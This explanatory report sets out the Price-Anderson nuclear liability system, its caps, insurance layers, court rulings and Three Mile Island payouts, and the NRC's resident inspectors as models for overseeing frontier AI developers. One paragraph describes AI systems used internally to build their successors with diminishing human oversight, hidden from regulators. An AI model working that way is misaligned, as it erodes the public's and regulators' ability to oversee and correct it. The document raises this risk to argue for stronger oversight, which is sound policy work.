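# Nuclear Liability Limits and Resident Inspectors as a Precedent for Governing AI Developers

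## What is the nuclear precedent, and why is it cited for AI?

The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 United States law, limits how much the nuclear power industry must pay the public after a reactor accident and arranges in advance where the money will come from. Nuclear companies also need a federal license to build and run a reactor, and since the late 1970s the government has stationed full-time inspectors at their plants. Some writers on AI policy cite either the liability law or this federal supervision as a model for governing the companies that train the most capable AI systems.

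### Private reactors under federal license

For almost a decade after the Second World War, the United States government had a monopoly on atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not allow private commercial use and put the field, including weapons, under a new five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Congress allowed private commercial use in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, although the country had no pressing shortage of electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, by the government historians Walker and Wellock (2010), explains that officials feared Britain or the Soviet Union would pull ahead in civilian nuclear power and wanted to show that the technology behind the bomb also had peaceful uses.

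The 1954 Act let private companies build and operate reactors under federal licenses, which the AEC granted in two steps. A utility first submitted a safety analysis of its proposed reactor, and the AEC issued a construction permit if it found the analysis acceptable. Once the plant was complete and the AEC was satisfied that it met the safety requirements, the AEC issued a second license to load fuel and begin operation. The AEC could grant the construction permit without final technical data if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public, and it expected to settle the open safety questions during construction.

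The same Act made the AEC responsible for continuing the weapons program, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge that one agency could not do all three well, and a case from 1956 supports their view. A consortium of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design engineers had much less experience with than water-cooled reactors, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that the available information gave no assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC's own staff was more hopeful because the company had promised further tests. In August the commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Their chairman, Lewis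 Strauss, had let slip at a congressional hearing in June that he already planned to attend the groundbreaking.

In Walker and Wellock's reading, AEC officials found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors. They do not conclude that the agency neglected safety. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, had its staff consider whether to separate the regulators from the promoters. The staff advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. The AEC kept both roles for almost two more decades.

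### Why companies and insurers held back

By August 1955, five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, but most utilities waited. They hesitated because a nuclear plant would cost far more to build and run than one burning fossil fuel, and engineers did not yet know how well steel would last inside a working reactor. The government eased some of these problems by offering research in its national laboratories and waiving, for seven years, its charges for lending nuclear fuel.

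Industry leaders thought a nuclear disaster very unlikely, but a company that caused one might owe more than it was worth. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million of claims per reactor. That was far more than any other American industry could buy, but it still looked too small to cover the deaths, injuries and property damage that a serious accident could cause around a plant. Insurers also had no record of past losses at commercial reactors, which they would ordinarily use to set premiums.

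H.R. Searing, chairman of Consolidated Edison, told Congress that the company would keep building its Indian Point plant near New York City but would not load fuel until someone resolved the insurance question. Francis McCune of General Electric, which supplied reactors, went further in 1957 and threatened to stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois if Congress did not act. Both companies stood to gain from the law they wanted, so these warnings are weak evidence of what they would have done without it. There is better support for the broader claim that uncertainty over liability slowed private entry into nuclear power. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study for nuclear contractors with their own stake in the law, reaches that conclusion. Walker and Wellock, who wrote for the regulator, describe reluctance even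 among nuclear power's keenest supporters in industry.

With the liability bill pending, the Joint Committee asked for a study of how bad a reactor accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory produced *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* in 1957, better known by its report number, WASH-740. The analysts took a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat and calculated the effects of the worst accidents they thought possible. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the most damaging sequence, in which the reactor suddenly loses its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment structure meant to hold in the radioactive material fail. Such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Time magazine, looking back on the report in the 1970s, also gave its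 figure of 43,000 injured.

The AEC stressed that such an accident was very unlikely. Based on a poll of experts, it guessed that the chance was about one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. Combined with the 1957 damage estimate of $7 billion, that probability implies an expected property loss of only $7,000 per reactor per year, which would make the premium trivial. When the AEC tried again in the mid-1960s, one contractor had so little operating data that it could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With the same damage estimate, the expected loss could be as high as $14 million per reactor per year, two thousand times as much. A second attempt produced odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion, and the AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates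 useless. Even an insurer who knew the correct average loss would have needed billions of dollars available in the year of an accident.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957, adding $500 million of government cover to the $60 million that private insurers offered. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed figure because it could not reliably estimate the damage from an accident. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson, who sponsored the bill with Representative Melvin Price, chose $500 million rather arbitrarily to avoid giving the industry a blank check. The combined $560 million equaled 8 percent of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case.

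### Liability, caps, insurance and indemnity

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the defendant was careless. Under strict liability, the victim need only prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from Price-Anderson, describes the original 1957 law as imposing strict liability. According to Brown's history, Congress introduced something close to it only in 1966, by making companies give up most of their legal defenses after an exceptionally severe release of radioactive material.

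A liability cap is the most that the industry must pay for one accident, however large the damage. Insurance and indemnity are two ways to ensure that money is available to pay claims up to the cap. An insurer charges a premium and pays claims up to an agreed limit. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability, and in the nuclear case the government made that promise.

Suppose an accident under the 1957 terms had done $2 billion of damage. Private insurers would have paid the first $60 million and the government, under its indemnity, the next $500 million. The company would have owed nothing more. Victims would have received the remaining $1.44 billion only if Congress had voted to provide it. The sums have since grown, and for large reactors the industry now funds all compensation up to the cap, which is about $16.3 billion per accident according to the Congressional Research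 Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

The main dates in the history of the two halves are these:

- 1954: The Atomic Energy Act opens reactors to private companies under AEC license.
- 1957: Congress passes the Price-Anderson Act.
- 1974: The AEC begins a two-year trial of inspectors based at or near reactor sites. The GAO (1979), Congress's audit office, records two inspectors covering four sites.
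- 1975: The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes over the regulation of nuclear power from the AEC, which Congress had voted to abolish the year before.
- 1979: A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melts down. The accident leads to more claims than any other in the Act's history, and to payments of about $71 million.
- 2024: Congress extends the government's authority to bring new reactors under the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

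The liability law is seventeen years older than the first trial of on-site inspectors. The NRC had already posted twenty inspectors to plants in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The accident sped up the program's expansion but did not prompt its creation.

### The idea for AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of producing their systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Writers on AI compare the industry to nuclear power in the 1950s partly because both have a few large companies, and partly because of the kind of harm those companies might cause. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues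 that advances in AI appear to pose risks as large and as uncertain as nuclear power did when it was new. An AI catastrophe, like a meltdown, might cost more than the company responsible could pay, and past losses are little guide to how likely one is.

A reactor endangers the public mainly once it is running, and it cannot run without an operating license. An AI model, by contrast, may do harm through internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) warns that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research, so that AI systems help build their successors with less and less human oversight and without outside regulators knowing. A government inspector would therefore need to see how a developer uses its models internally,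 because oversight that begins at public release would come too late to prevent this kind of harm.

Together, the two nuclear arrangements suggest a bargain. The law would cap a frontier developer's liability to the public for a catastrophe and ensure that money was available up to that cap. In return, the government would get continuous access to the company, instead of occasional audits or a test before each release. Its inspectors could examine the models used inside the company as well as those on sale, question staff, and read internal safety records.

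Most authors borrow only one half of the nuclear precedent, either the liability scheme or the resident inspectors. Trout borrows the liability scheme, proposing that developers alone bear strict but limited liability and be required to carry insurance. Insurers would do most of the monitoring, alongside whatever public regulation exists. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also concentrates on insurance, and asks whether frontier companies would be "judgment-proof", meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award against them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* draws on how nuclear law divides losses among private insurers and governments. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* draws instead on the NRC's resident inspectors and the teams that supervise large banks. It argues for regulators who follow individual AI companies continuously, with wide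 rights to information, and treats an office on the premises as optional.

Kierans and colleagues come closest to combining liability limits with resident inspectors. They see the Price-Anderson Act as a way to reward companies for meeting rigorous safety standards, with a liability cap as the incentive and a federal body to certify compliance. But certifying a company's safety practices involves much less oversight than stationing a government inspector on site.

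It matters whether a proposal cites the liability cap, the resident inspectors or both, because each changes what the other has to achieve. A cap alone reduces what a company pays for an accident it causes. Inspection alone takes up a company's time and exposes its secrets, and offers it nothing in return. A proposal for both depends on two further claims: that inspectors can restore whatever pressure toward safety the cap removes, and that developers want a cap enough to let inspectors in. The payments after Three Mile Island are not evidence for either claim, and neither is a good record of resident inspectors finding faults. Testing the claims requires examining how the cap and the inspectors affected each other in the nuclear industry, and whether anyone ever accepted inspectors in exchange for a cap.

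## How does the Price-Anderson liability system work?

A company that wants to run a commercial power reactor in the United States must first arrange money to compensate the public for an accident. Congress made this "financial protection" a condition of the license in what is now 42 U.S.C. § 2210. The owner of a large reactor must buy liability insurance for its own site. If the damage from an accident at any large reactor exceeds that site's insurance, the owners of all large reactors must make payments toward the excess. The industry's total liability for an accident is capped at the sum of the insurance and these payments.

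### Insurance for each site

A licensee may offer private indemnities or its own funds instead of insurance. In practice, licensees have always bought insurance, according to a draft report to Congress that the NRC's chairman, Hanson (2021), approved with edits in *Response Sheet*. This insurance forms the primary layer of coverage.

A reactor counts as large if it can produce at least 100 megawatts of electricity, as every US commercial reactor now can. The licensee of a large reactor must carry the most insurance that private companies will sell "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms". The size of this primary layer therefore depends on what insurers will sell, not on an estimate of the possible damage. The American Nuclear Society notes that the requirement rose from $450 million to $500 million on January 1, 2024. One policy covers a whole site, so a plant with three reactors has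 the same primary cover as a plant with one.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of property and casualty companies, is the only group that sells these policies. Pooling suits this business because there are few customers and a single loss could be enormous. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, roughly 0.2 percent of the sum insured. All other U.S. property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living near a plant cannot claim for contamination on its home insurance and depends on the Price-Anderson money.

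### Premiums that fall due after an accident

Unlike an ordinary premium, a retrospective premium is due only if an accident somewhere causes more damage than the primary layer can cover. The owners of all large reactors then split the excess equally per reactor, up to about $158.0 million per reactor for each accident. They pay at most about $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. The company whose reactor failed owes the same retrospective premium for that reactor as other companies owe for each reactor that had no accident.

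The scheme depends on dozens of companies paying large bills at a bad time for their industry, so Congress gave the NRC several powers to deal with that. The NRC can guarantee a licensee's payment and recover the money later, if necessary through a claim on the plant and its revenues. Its agreement with the licensee can also provide for automatic loss of the license. If the full yearly charge would cause a company or its customers undue hardship, the NRC can postpone part of it, with interest. According to the financial analysis in Hanson's draft, the licensees it examined could afford a yearly charge of at most $20 million to $50 million. The present limit is near the bottom of that range.

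If claims and legal costs together exceed everything the two layers can provide, each owner owes a surcharge of up to 5 percent of the maximum premium, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The full calculation of the cap is:

Cap = primary layer + (number of large reactors × maximum premium × 1.05)

By the Congressional Research Service's February 2025 figures, $500 million plus 95 premiums of $158.0 million comes to about $15.5 billion, and the surcharge raises the total to about $16.3 billion. The NRC still counted 95 participating reactors in July 2025, made up of 94 operating reactors and Unit 1 of the San Onofre plant. The dollar amounts were unchanged as of July 15, 2026, in the eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*, the online edition of the NRC's liability rules.

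### Two accidents, worked through

The table applies these figures to an accident that does $6 billion of damage to the public and to one that does $90 billion.

| | $6 billion accident | $90 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary layer pays | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums pay | $5.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge pays | nothing | $0.75 billion |
| Left to Congress | nothing | about $74 billion |
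| Each reactor owes | about $58 million | about $166 million |
| Yearly installments | 3 | 7 |

In the $6 billion case, each owner would pay $24.7 million per reactor in the first year, the same in the second and about $8.5 million in the third. The industry can contribute at most $2.35 billion a year, so only $2.85 billion would be on hand in the first year, including the primary layer. If valid claims exceeded the money on hand, the NRC would have to ask Congress to advance the difference, or borrow it from the Treasury if Congress had approved such borrowing. Later premiums would repay the advance with interest.

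Both sums are plausible for a severe accident. When plant owners apply to renew their licenses, they submit risk studies that include estimates of economic damage outside the plant. Hanson's draft gives the estimates for the most extreme accident in each study, which range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The $6 billion example is therefore close to the lowest of these estimates, and the highest would exceed the cap by about $40 billion. The $90 billion example corresponds to the 2011 disaster at Fukushima, Japan, where three reactors released radiation. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public there has exceeded that sum.

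For a similar accident in the United States, the same analysts calculate a much higher cap of $47.8 billion by assuming that every owner would pay the full premium three times, once for each damaged reactor. But Congress set the cap for "a single nuclear incident", so a court that treated three meltdowns at one plant as one incident would limit the industry's liability to $16.3 billion. That would leave about $74 billion for Congress to address, compared with about $42 billion under the analysts' assumption.

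### Above the cap

Once a federal court finds that claims may exceed the cap, insurers and other payers can distribute only 15 percent of the cap, about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The court can then adopt a plan that divides the rest among claims for injuries, property damage and illnesses that may not appear for years. Without such a plan, people who filed early could use up the fund before others knew they were ill.

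The President has 90 days from the court's finding to send Congress an estimate of the uncovered damage, suggestions for raising the money and at least one compensation plan. The Act commits Congress to "full and prompt compensation", but Congress has set no money aside and would still have to vote for any plan. The cap protects the industry from further court awards, but Congress kept the right to raise the money through a special tax on reactor licensees.

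### How industry money replaced the government's

In 1965, Congress began to reduce the government's $500 million share of the original cap by providing that this indemnity would fall by one dollar for every dollar of private insurance above $60 million. The next year it added the waiver of legal defenses, which did not change the amounts.

In 1975 the U.S. Congress made a larger change by creating the retrospective premium, which was "deferred in whole or major part" until damage exceeded the primary layer or seemed likely to. The maximum premium was then $5 million per reactor. The liability cap stayed at $560 million, so each new reactor reduced the government's share by another $5 million. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor. Eighty premiums came to $400 million, which together with $160 million of private insurance covered the whole cap, so the government's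 indemnity for large reactors fell to zero.

The U.S. Code provides an NRC indemnity only for licensees that must carry less than $560 million of financial protection, and large reactors have had to carry more than that for over forty years. The Congressional Research Service describes the NRC as indemnifying its reactor licensees against awards above the cap, but under the current statute that cannot be right for large reactors.

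By 1982 the cap had lost most of its value to inflation. In 2019 dollars, $560 million was worth $5 billion when Congress passed the Act and $1.48 billion when the government's share ended. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor, with a yearly limit of $10 million, and added the 5 percent surcharge. This raised the cap to $7.34 billion. With the old $5 million premium and the same reactors, the cap would have been only about $700 million. The 1988 amendments also covered the cost of precautionary evacuations, gave federal courts jurisdiction over all claims from nuclear accidents and restricted punitive damages.

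In 2005 Congress raised the premium again, to $95.8 million, and the yearly limit to $15 million. It also tied the yearly limit to inflation, as it had done with the premium in 1988. The 2024 extension raised the limits for accidents abroad involving Energy Department contractors from $500 million to $2 billion but did not change the layers for commercial reactors.

| Year | Private insurance per site | Maximum premium per reactor, with any surcharge | Government indemnity | Cap |
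|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | none | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $5 million | none | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $66 million | none | $7.34 billion |
| 2020 | $450 million | $138 million | none | $13.4 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $166 million | none | $16.3 billion |

The liability cap rose in nominal terms between 1988 and 2020 but fell after adjusting for inflation. The 1988 cap was worth $15.9 billion in 2019 dollars, more than the 2020 cap. Premiums kept pace with inflation, but the number of operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020, and each reactor that leaves the scheme now reduces the total cover by about $166 million.

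### Reactors under 100 megawatts

The 1957 arrangement still applies to small reactors. Their owners pay no retrospective premiums, and the government provides up to $500 million above their private insurance. For most small power reactors, the NRC sets the amount of insurance by a formula. It multiplies $185 for each kilowatt of heat the reactor is allowed to produce by a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the population nearby. The minimum is $4.5 million and the maximum is $74 million.

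The owner of a reactor licensed to produce 200 megawatts of heat would need $37 million of insurance in a thinly populated area, and the government's $500 million would bring the cap to $537 million. In the most crowded areas, the insurance requirement would double to $74 million. The government's share would then fall to $486 million, because private insurance above $60 million reduces it dollar for dollar, and the cap would be $560 million. Under the rates in the eCFR, the owner would pay $6,000 a year for the full $500 million of government cover.

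The 100-megawatt threshold applies to each reactor rather than to the whole plant, which produces some odd results. NuScale Power has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. The plant could generate 462 megawatts, but because each reactor is below the threshold, a single policy of at most $74 million would cover them all and the cap would be $560 million. A single 100-megawatt reactor would come under the $16.3 billion cap. In 2005, Congress also made a concession for groups of reactors at one site that have capacities of 100 to 300 megawatts each and no more than 1,300 megawatts combined. The owner pays retrospective premiums as if the group were one reactor. For six 120-megawatt reactors, the most the owner could owe in these premiums after an accident is $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million.

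In April 2026 the NRC proposed a faster licensing route for very small reactors, which it presented as a way to deploy them in large numbers (NRC 2026). The proposal would affect the liability regulations, among other rules, according to the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026).

### Channeling: who can be sued and who pays

Many companies help build and maintain a reactor, and any of them might contribute to an accident. Channeling means directing all claims from an accident, or the cost of paying them, to the operator. American law channels the cost. Victims may still sue the maker of a faulty pump, but the operator's insurance and the retrospective premiums pay any award, because this "omnibus" coverage extends to anyone who may be legally liable for the accident. The cap also applies to the operator and the other companies together, so victims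 cannot exceed it by suing more defendants.

At Three Mile Island, the cover extended to the plant's owners and operators and to every company that had supplied design, engineering, maintenance or equipment. This helps victims, who can take their claims to the operator without first working out which supplier was at fault. Brown (2021), writing for a group of energy contractors, argues that the arrangement makes claims quicker to process and settle. Contractors also benefit because someone else pays for their mistakes.

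The main international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, go further than Price-Anderson by making the operator the only party that victims can sue for nuclear damage. A court would dismiss a claim against a pump maker, for example. The United States belongs to neither treaty, but in 2008 it ratified the later Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which has a special clause allowing it to keep the Price-Anderson system. Trout's proposal that AI developers alone should bear liability is therefore closer to the Paris and Vienna treaties than to the American law it cites as a precedent.

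### When victims need not prove fault

Under the 1957 Act, the law of the state where the accident happened determined whether a victim had to prove carelessness, and many states required it. Congress addressed this problem in 1966, but only for the worst accidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* mistakenly attributes strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to the 1957 Act.

Under the 1966 amendments, the NRC uses clauses in its indemnity agreements and in licensees' insurance policies to make companies give up certain legal defenses if an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" happens. The companies can no longer argue that they were not at fault or that the victim's own conduct contributed to the harm, and they lose any immunity they have as charities or public bodies. They also cannot object that a claim is too old if the victim sues within three years of when the victim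 learned, or reasonably could have learned, of the injury and its cause. The 1966 version set an outer limit of ten years after the accident, which Congress extended to twenty years in 1975 and abolished in 1988. Removing the limit matters for cancers that take decades to appear.

Even with the waiver, companies can argue that a victim failed to take reasonable steps to reduce the damage, or caused the harm on purpose. The waiver does not apply to claims above the cap. Victims must still prove that they suffered an injury or loss and that radioactive material from the accident caused it.

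None of this applies unless the NRC formally declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. It must find both that a substantial amount of radioactive material or radiation has escaped the site and that the release has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage to people or property offsite. A large but harmless release does not qualify, and neither does a smaller one that injures a few people. For all other accidents, state law applies unless it conflicts with the Act. Hanson's draft notes that almost all states have since adopted strict liability, so the waiver matters less than it did in 1966. However, most federal courts now decide these cases by a different standard, so state strict liability helps claimants less than it seems to.

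### What the courts decided

The Supreme Court upheld the cap without dissent in 1978, in *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. The challengers argued that the limit violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Court found that the cap was neither arbitrary nor irrational, because it served Congress's aim of encouraging private companies to build and run nuclear plants. It also accepted the amount of the cap, $560 million. It did not decide whether the cap was good policy.

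Punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, were more contentious. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), a case about a worker contaminated with plutonium, the company argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, and that punitive damages under state law amounted to regulation. The federal government supported this argument. The Supreme Court rejected it, relying partly on the history of the Price-Anderson Act, although the claim did not fall under the Act.

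Congress responded in 1988 by barring punitive damages against anyone for whom the government "is obligated to make payments" under an indemnity agreement covering the accident. In 1995 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, held that this ban protected only government money, so private insurance and retrospective premiums could still be used to pay punitive damages. It suggested that if money ran short, judges should put compensation for injured people ahead of punitive damages. At least one lower court had read the ban more broadly, in a case about an Energy Department contractor. On the Third Circuit's reading, the ban does little for the owner of a large reactor, because the government no longer funds any of the coverage. The draft that Hanson approved contained a request for Congress to settle the question, but the 2024 amendments did not settle it.

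The 1995 ruling came from the Three Mile Island litigation, which also produced the most important decision on what victims must prove. The accident led to more than 150 cases in various courts, one reason Congress gave federal courts jurisdiction over such claims in 1988. Congress applied the change to cases already under way, which the Third Circuit upheld in 1991. The plaintiffs then had to show that the companies had breached a standard of care, the level of caution the law required.

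The Third Circuit adopted the numerical limits on radiation doses in federal safety regulations as the standard of care. The plaintiffs had wanted a more flexible standard, such as the NRC's principle that plants should keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". Most federal courts have followed the Third Circuit, though a few have applied the more flexible principle or state law. Under the majority rule, a company that kept the public's exposure below the federal limit has met its duty, even if it could easily have reduced the exposure further. Liability in these cases therefore adds no pressure to do better than the regulator requires. The rule also means that a limit the government set in advance decides whether a company met its duty in a private lawsuit years later.

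Proving the cause of an illness is harder still. Radiation raises the risk of cancers that many people develop anyway, and most states require victims to show that the accident more likely than not caused their illness. In *Cotroneo v. Shaw Environment & Infrastructure* (2011), people who had cleaned up radioactive material proved that they had been exposed but lost because they could not rule out other causes. In 1990, a presidential commission had warned that existing law would reject many deserving claims. It recommended paying victims in proportion to the probability that radiation had caused their cancer, with no payment to those below a minimum probability. Congress held hearings on the report but took no further action.

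### Payments after Three Mile Island

The insurers paid quickly for the immediate costs of the 1979 accident. Money was available by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children near the plant to leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they did not use. The NRC reports that families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last litigation ended in 2003.

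The insurers paid roughly $71 million for the Three Mile Island accident, $42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses. Legal costs come out of the same primary layer as compensation, so a long court fight can reduce what is left for victims. There was enough for both at Three Mile Island, where the payments used about half of the primary layer or less. Accounts differ on whether that layer was $140 million or $160 million, probably because the requirement rose from the lower figure to the higher in 1979.

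Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid. The Price-Anderson Act did not cover that cost because it excludes damage to the plant. The NRC responded with a separate rule, which now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to stabilize and decontaminate a reactor after an accident. No accident has yet caused enough damage to the public to exhaust the primary layer. As a result, no reactor owner has paid a retrospective premium to compensate victims, and Congress has never had to decide what to pay above the cap.

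## What do resident inspectors do, and what can they not do?

The Price-Anderson Act settles who pays after a nuclear accident. The company that runs the reactor is responsible for preventing one, and NRC inspectors check how well it does this. Resident inspectors work full-time at one plant and have an office there. They can go wherever regular plant employees can go, but they cannot fine the company, change its license or order it to shut down a reactor.

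### Inspection from regional offices

Before 1978, NRC inspectors worked from five regional offices and traveled to the plants. They typically visited an operating reactor about twice a month, for two or three days each time. Volgenau (1977), in *NRC Inspection Alternatives*, told the NRC's commissioners that inspectors spent about 25 percent of their time on site and most of the rest in the office, preparing for visits and writing them up. Even at the plant, they mostly read records. Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980), in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*, estimated that inspectors spent roughly a fifth of their on-site time watching work, which comes to about 5 percent of their working hours.

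NRC officials believed that "safety cannot be inspected into a plant", so inspectors checked whether the company's own quality controls worked instead of approving each pump and weld themselves. Volgenau, who directed the inspection office, defended this principle but conceded that the NRC had to place a lot of trust in company records. His staff said that any inspection program that failed to convince the public would attract suspicion, whatever its technical merits, so the NRC wanted resident inspectors partly to reassure people.

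After the trial of 1974 to 1976, the NRC found that its two locally based inspectors had spent more time on site and knew the plants better. It saw no clear evidence that they had lost their objectivity, but two inspectors were too few to settle that question.

Volgenau then gave the commissioners five options, with these projections for 1981:

| Option | Inspection office staff | Yearly cost | Hours on site |
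|---|---|---|---|
| Regional inspectors only | 925 | $43.1 million | 175,000 |
| Some inspectors near clusters of plants | 1,098 | $51.3 million | 220,000 |
| Full-time inspectors at every site | 1,147 | $55.4 million | 375,000 |
| Inspectors at operating plants day and night | 1,410 | $66.9 million | 825,000 |
| Full-time inspectors plus a constant watch in control rooms | 1,784 | $80.5 million | 1,320,000 |

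Volgenau recommended full-time inspectors at every site, but not round-the-clock coverage. Moving from regional inspectors to full-time residents would cost about $62 per extra hour on site, while extending to round-the-clock coverage would cost only about $26 per further hour. But Volgenau thought those further hours would be worth little, because little of significance happened outside the main shift and the NRC would struggle to give highly qualified people challenging work at night. Volgenau also warned that full-time posting carried the greatest risk to inspectors' objectivity.

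The commissioners approved the plan in June 1977, two months after the President asked the NRC to put inspectors at reactor sites. Funding arrived in July 1978, but the NRC had trouble moving people at short notice. Greher and colleagues count 18 resident inspectors in place by the end of 1978, 11 of them at operating reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the total at 20.

### Three Mile Island

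At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The company notified the NRC's regional office at about 7:45 a.m., according to the notice the NRC (1979) issued that day.

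The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded in *The Need for Change* that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also faulted their training, which had not prepared them for so confusing a situation, and the written procedures, which could have led them to do the wrong thing. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor system, had warned that operators at another plant had made a similar mistake. The engineer urged colleagues to send out clear instructions, but operators received none. The containment held in most of the radiation, and the commission found that the main health effect was mental stress.

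Three Mile Island had no resident inspector. It is not on the list of sites with residents in 1978 and 1979 that Denton (1980), the NRC's director of reactor regulation, sent to a member of the public. Donald Haverkamp, the regional inspector responsible for the plant, had visited from March 19 to 23 and again on March 26, two days before the accident. In the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island's *Deposition of Donald R. Haverkamp* (1979), Haverkamp said under oath that the task at Unit 2 was to review the company's reports of past malfunctions, which required only talking to engineers and reading records in trailers inside the gate. Haverkamp did not enter Unit 2's control room, turbine building or auxiliary building. One report concerned a temporary repair to a safety valve, which Haverkamp confirmed from the company's paperwork without seeing the valve.

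In the *Report of Special Review Group, Office of Inspection and Enforcement* (1979), a team of NRC staff counted 81 inspections of the Unit 2 reactor by 46 different inspectors after February 1976. The NRC had changed the lead inspector twice during testing and startup. The team also noted that the NRC had independently calculated that the reactor's cooling system was leaking more than the license allowed, although the company's own calculation had not shown this.

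A resident inspector working the ordinary day shift would have been at home when the accident began, but might have reached the control room hours before the company called the regional office. A resident might also have noticed beforehand the problem that left the steam generators without their backup water supply when the operators needed it. After the accident, the NRC planned to have inspectors check for themselves that safety systems were properly set up, according to its *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*. These points don't prove that a resident would have prevented the accident.

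By April 2, the NRC had assigned resident inspectors to every operating plant designed by Babcock & Wilcox. In July 1979 the commissioners decided to place at least two at most sites, and the target for the end of fiscal 1980 rose from 76 inspectors to 157. Staffing reached 94 percent of the target by December 1980. By 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

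### The GAO's review in 1979

The GAO wrote *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979) after a Senate committee asked it to examine the inspection program. Its auditors interviewed officials at NRC headquarters and three of the NRC's five regional offices, visited two plants, spoke to industry and consumer groups, and analyzed earlier studies. They had to rely on opinion for much of their assessment because the NRC had no agreed way to measure whether inspection worked.

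The GAO agreed with the NRC's new head of inspection that nobody could tell what a high or low number of reported violations meant. One resident had reported 14 in a year and another only 2. An NRC official speculated that low numbers meant residents were losing their objectivity, while another thought residents might be passing their findings to regional inspectors. A low number could also mean that a plant was well run.

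The auditors had clearer evidence about how inspectors spent their time. The NRC wanted inspectors to watch work at the plant but had given them long lists of routine checks, including many reviews of records. One inspector called the procedures "cookbook" work and feared missing serious problems while following them. Residents also spent 20 to 25 percent of their time on clerical tasks. Some spent six to eight hours a week collecting mail from post offices as far as 30 miles away, because the NRC worried that a company could tamper with letters sent to the plant.

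Greher and colleagues, reporting for the NRC four months later, were more positive. From October 1978 to June 1979, residents spent about 95 percent of their working time on site and 53 percent on inspection, compared with 29 percent on inspection for regional inspectors. By this measure, the program had nearly doubled the inspection each person did, but residents still spent almost half their time on other work.

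Some resident inspectors had gone to plants they volunteered for instead of the plants that performed worst. An NRC official blamed quotas, which regional offices could meet only by letting inspectors choose their plants. The GAO recommended sending inspectors to the weakest plants first, training them better and keeping the regional specialists. It endorsed using resident inspectors and regional specialists together, but could not say whether resident inspectors had made the public safer.

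### Daily work and access

Every plant now has at least two resident inspectors. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, walk through the plant, and watch tests and repairs. They also check that the company has recorded known problems and fixed them. The plan written after the Three Mile Island accident listed some faults inspectors should look for, such as the wrong lubricant in a machine or unauthorized wires that bypass part of a control circuit. Employees can take safety concerns to a resident inspector, who passes them on to the NRC.

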